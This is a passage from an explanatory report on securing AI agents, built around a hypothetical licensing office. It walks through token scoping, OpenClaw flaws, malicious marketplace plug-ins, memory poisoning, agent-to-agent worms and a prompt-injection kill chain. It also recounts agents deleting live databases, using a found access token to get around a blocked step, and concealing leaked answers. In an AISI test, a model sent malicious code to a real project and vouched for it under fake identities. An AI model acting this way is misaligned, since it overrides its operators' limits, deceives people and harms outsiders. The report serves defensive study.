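3. The software around the model attaches the token to each tool call.
4. The system that receives the call checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions. If the agent searches for another café's file, the case-file system refuses.
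5. The token expires, and the next application needs a new one.

The model must not influence what the token covers. If it could request a token for any file and the server always issued it, an injected instruction could reach any file by first making the model request a token for it. The office could ask an officer to approve each token, but NIST warns that frequent requests lead to consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

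Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so a thief could use one until it expires. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also requires the presenter to prove that it holds a secret key. Traditional tokens tend to define permissions coarsely, for example by allowing all writing to the register. Rich Authorization Requests allow finer limits, like those for the café. Developers are also working on Transaction Tokens, which would carry permissions along a chain of agents and narrow them at each handover.

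On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers can issue, verify and revoke tokens securely.

Some readers correctly objected in comments under NIST's August post that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does there. If the café owner's email tricks the agent into approving sixty tables instead of six, the register will accept the entry because the token permits entries.

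### The NCCoE's concept paper

Most of these standards were not designed with AI agents in mind. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, wants to find out how well they fit. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on this in February. It would explore how to:

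- distinguish agents from people
- grant agents rights and enforce the limits
- link each agent to the user it acts for
- log an agent's actions under its own identity
- track where its prompts and data came from

Tracking prompts and data alongside the procurement log would let an investigator see what the agent had read before it approved the payment.

The proposed trials cover agents inside an organisation that help office staff, analyse security data or develop software. They initially exclude retrieval-augmented generation, the technique EchoLeak exploited in Copilot, and outside agents from untrusted sources.

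Much of the paper consists of questions to the public. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from many sources. For example, a licensing officer might be allowed to open any single case file but not to see a list of the home addresses of every trader with a criminal record.

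The comment period ended on 2 April, and the paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November conference talk. The NCCoE used the comments for its August post, then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. It has also published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The "SI" in the title of the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

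In November, the page still listed the project's status as soliciting comments, and Galluzzo's announcement described the demonstration as planned. The NCCoE had not yet produced the practice guide that the concept paper names as the ultimate goal. The government also had no unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies, according to August remarks by the intelligence official Doug Cossa quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An office doesn't have to wait for the guide or a common federal system, because the basic tools for short-lived, narrowly limited tokens already exist.

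### Trimming the licensing agent

Suppose the licensing office has 12,000 case files and 3,000 current licences, and set up its agent in a hurry using the shared service account. It could trim the agent's privileges like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Service account shared with the lookup page and the reporting program | The agent's own identity, linked to the responsible officer |
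| Credential | One permanent key | A new token for each application, valid for fifteen minutes |
| Mailbox | Read all messages, including staff correspondence | Read the new application |
| Case files | Search and read all 12,000 | Read the applicant's file, without any criminal-record check |
| Register | Add, change or delete any entry | Add one entry for this application |
| Replies | Write to any address and attach any file | Send one reply to the applicant, without attachments |

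Before the agent's permissions are trimmed, one successful injection could expose every case file, alter all 3,000 licences and use whatever rights the reporting program has. Afterwards, it can only read the attacker's own file, add one register entry and send one reply. The agent still reads outside text and can still send information out, but the only private data it can leak in this way is about the attacker. Repeated attempts still make a success more likely, but even a hundred successes would not expose everyone's records.

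The attacker can still obtain an undeserved permit, because granting permits is the agent's job. Trimming the agent's permissions also makes some legitimate work harder. To decide whether six tables fit on the pavement, the agent may need to know what the café next door already has. An officer would have to check this, or the office would have to let the agent read licences for the same street.

Limiting the agent's reach also depends on how the case-management software identifies the application. If the software takes the reference number from the email, an attacker can quote someone else's number and the agent will receive a token for that person's file. The software would then be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, using the office's authority on a file that a stranger had named. The office can prevent this by having applicants log in and taking the number from their accounts.

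## Plug-ins, memory and connected agents

The trimmed licensing agent's tokens expire after fifteen minutes, but other parts of an agent last much longer. A plug-in stays installed, notes from one licence application can remain in memory when the next arrives, and connected agents continue to treat its messages as trusted. An attacker who corrupts one of these may not have to inject malicious instructions again for every task.

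OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind Futian's "digital employees", is a useful case because many people installed it in early 2026 and many researchers then examined it. Users run it on their own machines and send it instructions through chat apps such as WeChat. An April 2026 guide to such agents from AIIA, a Chinese AI industry alliance, stresses that OpenClaw has system-level privileges. It can run commands, open files and operate a browser. Requests for these actions pass through its gateway, the program that receives messages and checks permissions, so anyone who controls the gateway has extensive control of the computer.

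### OpenClaw's default settings and flaws

Many early installations left the gateway open. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports an alert from a centre under China's Ministry of Public Security, which said that the default settings let any external address connect, remote access required no authentication, and the software could store API keys and chat records in plaintext. *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the Chinese university UCAS, warns that an intruder who finds the keys can use the owner's AI services at the owner's expense.

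According to Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, older OpenClaw gateways listened on all of a computer's network connections instead of accepting connections only from programs on the same computer. The notice cites monitoring data showing that more than 340,000 instances were reachable from the public internet. This figure doesn't measure how many were password-protected or how many were broken into.

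An owner who had closed the gateway to outsiders could still lose control of it with one click. The flaw, CVE-2026-25253, affected versions before 2026.1.29 and worked like this:

1. The victim clicks a link that opens OpenClaw's control page. The link contains a gateway address that the attacker has chosen.
2. The page connects to that address without asking and sends it the victim's stored token.
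3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the victim's real gateway, loosens the sandbox and the limits on tools, and runs commands.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the automatic connection and the leaked token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) also describes the takeover, and explains that it works even on a gateway that accepts only local connections because the victim's browser starts the exchange. OpenClaw's developers released a patch in late January, a few days before the public disclosure. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions a working demonstration by researchers but no confirmed widespread exploitation.

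More records followed. China's national vulnerability database logged 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities between 14 and 28 April, according to a Xinhua report in the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026). That is more than seven a day, and they ranged from access-control errors to critical code flaws. But the number measures how fast people were recording flaws, which isn't the same as how many were open to attack. GCVE (2026), another public vulnerability database, has three OpenClaw records from 27 and 28 April, and all three concern flaws that version 2026.3.31 fixed. The database also carries ratings by CISA, the US cyber security agency, of whether anyone was exploiting each flaw when the agency assessed it:

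| Record | Flaw | What an attacker gains | Fixed in | Exploitation | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | The control page sends its token to an address taken from a link | Control of the gateway | 2026.1.29 | Demonstration only | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-41366 | The software adds folders to its own list of permitted ones | Any file on the machine, including credentials | 2026.3.31 | None | GCVE |
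| CVE-2026-41385 | The configuration holds a private signing key in plaintext | The key | 2026.3.31 | None | GCVE |
| CVE-2026-41404 | A program can declare its own operator rights and keep them | Administrator rights | 2026.3.31 | None | GCVE |

CVE-2026-41366 is the most relevant to prompt injection because the model itself could trigger the file read. An attacker might have needed only to send an email that got the model to do so.

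The security firm Trail of Bits has since audited OpenClaw's code at the developers' request. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two high severity and none critical. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS contain the fixes. Some of the recurring faults resemble the problem with cached permissions that the six agencies warned about. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps, and the auditors concluded that a long-running task must lose access as soon as the owner revokes it.

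The defaults have improved less. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, added a secrets store that doesn't encrypt its contents on disk and a sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Flaws are still turning up, including a missing authorisation check in OpenClaw's Slack component that OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), a record from 26 September, rates as high severity.

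### Plug-ins that instruct the agent

OpenClaw will follow a malicious plug-in's instructions even when it is fully patched, because the attack needs no software flaw. Its plug-ins, called skills, are packages built around a text file of instructions, and users download them from a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority. The agent reads the skill as guidance on how to do its job and follows it with all the access its owner has granted.

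In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. An update to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that by 16 February the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, although their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Koi sells protection against such threats, but others also found malicious skills. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports hundreds detected within days, and China's virus response centre found many counterfeit skill packages containing trojans, programs that pose as something useful.

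Most of the skills in the main campaign had a professional-looking page listing a "prerequisite" that the user had to install before the skill would work. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive that automatic scanners couldn't open, containing a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, it was a command that fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, and that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi also found subtler skills. One had working code for searching a betting market, but a line around 180 lines into the code let the attacker run commands whenever the user searched. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's key file to a stranger.

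#### Look-alike names and persuasive descriptions

Koi counted 29 skills with names close to that of ClawHub's own installation tool, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", meant to catch people who mistype it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies call the general practice tool or agent squatting. An agent that searches for tools by itself can also mistake a lookalike for the real one.

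The agencies also warn about tool descriptions. A model chooses among tools by reading a short description of each, and it picks those with persuasive descriptions more often. Suppose the licensing agent can use two address-lookup services, and one is described as the official source that should always be tried first. If the agent follows that description, the service's owner receives the address in every application and can return planted instructions along with the postcode.

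Connecting to a plug-in can be dangerous even before the model reads anything. *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, another coding agent, which connects to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When a user began signing in to a malicious tool server, the server could run code on the user's Windows machine. OpenCode's developers have patched the flaw.

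#### What screening caught and missed

After the February findings, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. One hid its payload in a file with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Two others reused the fake prerequisite from the original campaign almost unchanged.

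The other two skills are harder for any scanner to deal with. Money-radar offered advice on banks and brokers. Each time someone used it, it first fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website, and the agent then recommended those products through links that earned the publisher commission. The publisher could change the list at any time after installation, so a check at publication could not have covered what the agent would recommend later. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to launch a token, which the operator could buy first at the lowest price.

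OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts, and Nvidia has helped screen new skills since June. Deleting a listing doesn't remove every copy, though. Trend Micro found code from skills that ClawHub had taken down still in ClawHub's code repository, and malicious skills on other skill sites. Uninstalling a skill may not be enough either, because some of the February skills posed as automatic updaters and set up a scheduled job on the computer that kept contacting the attacker after the owner had removed the skill.

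The licensing office could avoid most of this by limiting its agent to a list of approved tools and versions, as the six agencies recommend. Somebody would then have to read each new version before approving it, and the list would not stop an approved tool from fetching new instructions from a website.

### Memory that outlasts the task

Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker plants an instruction in those notes, it enters the model's context each time the agent starts work. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a weaker kind of persistence, in which the planted text stays in a document or an old email and takes effect only if a later search retrieves it. A malicious email about market stalls might sit in the licensing office's mailbox for months until someone applies for a stall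 and the agent's search retrieves it.

Memory could also undo some of the protection the office gained by limiting each token to one applicant's file. Suppose the office lets the agent keep a notes file on how it handled unusual cases.

1. The attacker applies for a stall and persuades the agent to note, as office procedure, that it should save each applicant's home address for later reference.
2. Over the next month the agent handles 200 applications. It reads each file with a valid token and adds the address to its notes.
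3. The attacker applies again and asks for a copy of the notes, and the agent puts them in its reply.

No tool call in this sequence breaks a token's rules. The private data moves from one application to another through the notes file, which the tokens don't cover. The office could block the theft by giving the agent a fresh memory for each application, but the agent would lose anything useful it had learned.

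Researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on real products. In September 2024, an attack called SpAIware used a web page to plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made ChatGPT leak data from later conversations. A similar attack worked on Windsurf, a coding assistant.

Lasting instructions can also be stored in places people don't usually think of as memory. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a network configuration flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running OpenClaw. The flaw let a malicious website reach Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, and alter the template that wraps around each prompt. Clearing the agent's notes would leave the altered template in place.

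AIIA advises providers to limit what goes into long-term memory, control access to it, and clear or expire old entries. Clearing entries is easier than inspecting them, because a model often writes notes in its own words, and a note about saving addresses may look the same whether it came from an officer or from a stranger's email. Unless the software stores the source of each note, an office that discovers an attack may have to delete everything the agent has saved since the attacker's first message.

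### Agents that trust one another

Hidden text in a report that a café owner uploads could influence the licensing agent indirectly, because that agent trusts the inspection agent. The inspection agent would pass on only a short message that the premises need no address check, and the office's filters for outside email may not apply to that message. AIIA warns that attackers can use a low-privilege agent as a springboard in this way.

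Later in the six agencies' scenario, the strain of repeatedly handing subtasks to one another leads some agents to produce false results, which others accept. One agent then selects a malicious outside tool that injects instructions. These compromise a neighbouring agent and spread because the agents trust one another, until the attacker reaches sensitive data. The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have demonstrated parts of it. A demonstration in October 2024 showed an injected prompt passing from agent to agent inside one system.

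Injected text can also make an agent pass it on to other agents. Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024, was an email that made an AI email assistant include the same malicious text in the messages it sent, infecting the recipients' assistants. In December 2025 a researcher demonstrated AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

Whether such a worm grows depends on how many other agents each infected one writes to, *k*, and on the chance that each of them obeys and passes the text on, *q*. On average, one infected agent infects

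*R* = *k* × *q*

others, and the outbreak grows if *R* is above 1. The licensing agent sends one reply per application, so an infected reply can reach at most one other agent, and *R* can't exceed 1. An agent that sends a newsletter to 500 traders is much more dangerous. If each trader had an agent that followed 2.87% of indirect injections, the failure rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Sol, *R* would be about 14.

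An average failure rate probably understates *q* for agents running the same model, because a worm reuses wording that has already worked. In the public competition, at least half of the attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against it again. If *q* is one half, a worm grows when each infected agent writes to three others. But the attacks were rerun in the same scenario, and real offices differ in their rules and tools, so the true value lies between the average failure rate and the rerun success rate.

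### The promptware kill chain

Military planners and, later, security teams have used the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, since a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to prompt injection. They argue that the term "injection" now understates attacks that behave like malware, and propose "promptware" instead. In their paper, which they published in January 2026 and revised on 10 February, they divide an attack into seven stages and sort 36 incidents and studies by the stages each one reached. The last column below adds the ClawHub cases, most of which came to light after they had collected theirs.

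| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 | Use by real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A planted instruction enters the model's context | 36 | Freysa, malicious skills |
| Privilege escalation | The instruction overcomes the model's training or rules against obeying it | 33 | Freysa |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model looks for files and tools worth using | 1 | Demonstration only |
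| Persistence | The instruction survives into later sessions | 17 | Malicious skills |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the hijacked agent new orders | 2 | money-radar, for product links |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or systems | 11 | Demonstrations only |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the data, money or damage they wanted | 36 | Freysa, letssendit |

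The paper uses "privilege escalation" in an unusual sense. The attacker gets a model that will use its existing rights for the attacker, but gains no new rights in any system. Attackers can skip stages, and no case in the paper includes more than five.

Nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations by researchers. The paper names Freysa as the first real financial loss. In November 2024, someone persuaded this AI agent to hand over about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, on the 482nd attempt. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid to try this, so it was hardly a theft. Brodt and colleagues also mention a theft from AIXBT, a trading agent, but one of the news reports they cite attributes it to a hacker who got into the agent's dashboard, which would make it an ordinary break-in.

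The paper demonstrates command and control through prompts alone in two cases. In one, a poisoned memory made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page that the attacker could edit. The money-radar skill affected real users in a similar way, since its publisher could redirect an installed agent by editing a file, although the file held only products and links as far as Unit 42 reports. Most attackers who can already run programs have little reason to use this method, because ordinary malware gives them a more reliable connection. The main ClawHub campaign used the agent mostly to deliver such malware.

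The paper also reports that attacks are going through more stages. No case from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 to January 2026. Agents gained memory and tools over that time, so the trend is plausible, but the sample consists of prominent cases and partly reflects what researchers found interesting to build. The scoring is also generous. EchoLeak counts as persistent because its email stayed in the mailbox, where Copilot could find it again, and by that standard almost any attack by email would count as persistent.

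Brodt and colleagues also reviewed the published defences and found that most research has focused on the first two stages. They list three defences against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. The licensing office has some protection against both if it has limited its agent's permissions, because a hijacked agent that can open only one file won't find much.

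## Damage without an outside attacker

Limiting an agent's permissions also helps when nobody has hijacked it, because an agent can delete records or switch off a protection while carrying out its task as it interprets it.

Suppose a manager in the licensing office tells the agent to clear out the expired stall licences, meaning that it should take them off the list that inspectors carry. The agent deletes the entries from the register instead, including those of traders waiting for a renewal. Her instruction could mean either. The next month, an officer handling an appeal finds no record that one of those traders ever had a licence. A colleague would probably have asked what she meant, or would have known that the office never deletes a licence.

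In the six agencies' example, the malicious insider's request to "clean up" the firewall logs is ambiguous in the same way. A technician who only wanted to compress the old logs could have typed the same words and lost the same evidence.

A clear order can also leave out something that matters. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise the time a server stays running. Security updates often require a restart, so the agent disables them, and the server accumulates known flaws. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Similarly, an agent that processes licence applications and is told to cut the average waiting time could reject every complicated application on the day it arrives.

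Agents also use access that nobody meant them to use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that ran an overly broad database query and saw answers it was not allowed to see. It submitted the leaked value but widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. Anthropic did not see this behavior in the final version, and was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

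### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him that he couldn't restore the database, but according to his posts at the time, the restore function worked. The deletion was possible because the agent that wrote experimental code could also write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically keep experimental code separate from live databases.

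Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, described a similar loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (2026). He had asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources. The agent chose to use Terraform, a program that creates and removes resources listed in a file. One command seemed cleaner than many. The file also listed the live course platform, so the command removed the platform, its database and the automatic backups. The agent could delete all of these because it was using Grigorev's cloud credentials. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored the data about a day later.

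In the third case, in April 2026, a coding agent in the Cursor editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was working on a test system when it ran into a credential problem and looked for a way around it. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its hosting provider, Railway, also accepted it for deleting storage. The backups were in the same storage, but Railway later recovered the data.

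All three owners got their data back, two of them only because their provider could retrieve something they couldn't. Three cases are too few to show how often owners recover their data, and these are probably not typical, because they are known only from the owners' own accounts. A company that lost customer records permanently has more reason to keep quiet. Deletion is also the easiest kind of damage to notice. If the licensing agent gave 200 licences the wrong expiry date, the register would keep working, and by the time a trader complained, the office's recent backups might all contain the wrong dates.

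### Why teams of agents check less

Having a second agent check the first may not reduce the risk. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also observe in groups of people. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored a problem or passed it to someone else.

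Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did reliably help, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. In the licensing office, the inspection agent might forward a doubtful report because the licensing agent makes the decision, while the licensing agent grants the permit because the inspection agent raised no objection. Adding a third agent to review both could make this worse unless the office makes one agent responsible for stopping doubtful permits.

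Teams of agents also make errors harder to trace. In one scenario from the six agencies, several agents jointly approve payments or update records and make an error. The organisation struggles to work out which agent or design choice caused it, because each agent handled only part of the task and the logs are fragmented.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The best-documented case of an agent causing trouble on its own occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders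 alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route.

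In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and guessed that the machine downloaded software from there. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test and proposed a change containing malicious code. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model then emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a person, and that when an outside developer warned them the code was malicious, it created a second false identity to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the model was still pressing them when it used up its token budget.

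AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The misconfigured instructions only partly explain this behavior. The agent did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

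#### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainers as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay of the run with simulated tools and no internet connection. Long tasks can exceed a model's context, so software periodically replaces the context with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious change, corrected its misleading wording, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue.

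With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked, or prepared to, in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The explicit ban was therefore far more effective than the evidence, but with so few samples, the true failure rate with the ban could be from about 3% to 31%.

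Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. An office learns little about what its agent will do halfway through a long task by asking the agent whether it would ever delete a valid licence.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why Mythos 5 said it believed the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though any programmer who uses such an assistant might have one. Some answers argued circularly that a proper exercise would never send it to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers think this was probably "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have rewarded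 models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence for this explanation indirect because they lack details of the training.

In Anthropic's own replays, according to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". This would explain why AISI's additions had so little effect by comparison, since they came when the model was about to submit its code. If so, a warning is most useful before the agent has settled on a plan, which is usually before anyone has noticed a problem.

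#### Whether newer models are safer

AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether other models would attack outsiders during a cybersecurity challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
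| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easy. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before finishing.

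Anthropic's later models attacked much less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI, however, can't rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models raised it far more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

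In October Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also said that the safeguards it ships with Fable 5, its general-release model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI is less confident about monitoring in general. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. AISI recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation.

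These results come from models doing cybersecurity challenges with their filters off, and AISI has no evidence on how far the results apply elsewhere. A licensing agent has no reason to attack a software project, but it could still misjudge whether an email came from a real trader or was part of a test, and act on the more convenient answer.

### Security incident or reliability fault

AISI declared a security incident as soon as it found the malicious code. Willison (2026) held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". According to Forkast, Anthropic had first described similar events in its own tests as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In one of those events, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package that 15 real systems downloaded. By October, Anthropic was calling the AISI case comparable in severity to that upload.

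Each description calls for a response from different people. The organisation running the agent fixes an operational failure, for example by closing a network connection. Only the developer can retrain a model that disregards limits. A security incident also involves outsiders, because someone has to warn the people affected and preserve the evidence. The AISI case required all three kinds of response. The institute tightened its controls, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted, and shared transcripts with Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator.

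An event can legally count as a security incident without an attacker. US federal law defines an incident partly as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority". An office whose agent revoked forty valid licences could call this a bug rather than an incident, because the agent's account had permission to edit the register. The argument is weak, since nobody approved the revocations, but a busy office has an incentive to make it. It is harder to make under the European Union's data protection law, which counts accidental destruction, loss or alteration of personal data as a breach. An organisation generally has to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

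A deadline that starts when an organisation learns of a problem has little effect if nobody is looking for problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems after a test was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. Bot Mutiny reports that in another test a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The Record noted in August that announcements of such incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

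At first, the licensing office can't tell whether the agent misread an order or obeyed a hidden instruction, because both leave the same forty revocations in the log under the same account. If staff file a fault report and restart the agent, they may erase the context that would have shown the difference, and a planted instruction in the mailbox could cause the same damage again. It is safer to treat unexplained changes as a security incident until someone has read what the agent read. Doing this for every wrong postcode would overwhelm investigators, so the office also needs a threshold, such as any unauthorised change that reached a trader or an inspector before an officer corrected it.

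## How public bodies classify the risks

Once the licensing office treats an unexplained change in its register as a security incident, someone has to record what kind of incident it was, and that classification affects who fixes it. If staff attribute the change to excessive permissions, the office's administrators need to reduce those permissions, but if staff attribute it to prompt injection, the administrators may send the case to the model's developer and leave the permissions as they were.

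Four official documents classify these risks: the six agencies' guidance, an attack taxonomy from NIST, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and an addendum on agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Each sorts the risks by a different principle, so the same event can fall under four unrelated headings.

### Five categories from six agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The document is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers both attacks on agents and harm that agents cause by themselves, such as when a coding agent deletes a live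 database unprompted.

They sort the risks into five categories:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its job requires, or someone steals or fakes its identity.
- Design and configuration: the organisation set the system up insecurely, for example with permission checks only at start-up, weak barriers between agents, or an outdated list of permitted commands.
- Behaviour: agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". This includes misread instructions, deception and manipulation by outsiders.
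- Structure: the connections between agents, tools and outside components let a fault or an attack spread.
- Accountability: nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or why.

Most of these categories are causes, meaning weaknesses that let harm happen. Accountability is different because a poor log makes a change to someone's licence harder to find and explain, but doesn't cause it. The agencies also put factual errors by language models under accountability, where few people would look for them. If the licensing agent invented an inspection result, for example, most officers would put that under behaviour.

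Prompt injection has no category of its own. The agencies first mention it before the five categories, as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and again when they explain how outside data sources widen the opportunities for attack. They also include it under behaviour, as a way of manipulating an agent, and their scenario for structural risk includes a malicious tool that injects instructions. The NSA announcement summarises behaviour risks as goal misalignment, specification gaming, deceptive behaviour and emergent capabilities. It leaves out manipulation, so someone who learned the categories from the announcement would probably not classify a malicious email as a behaviour risk.

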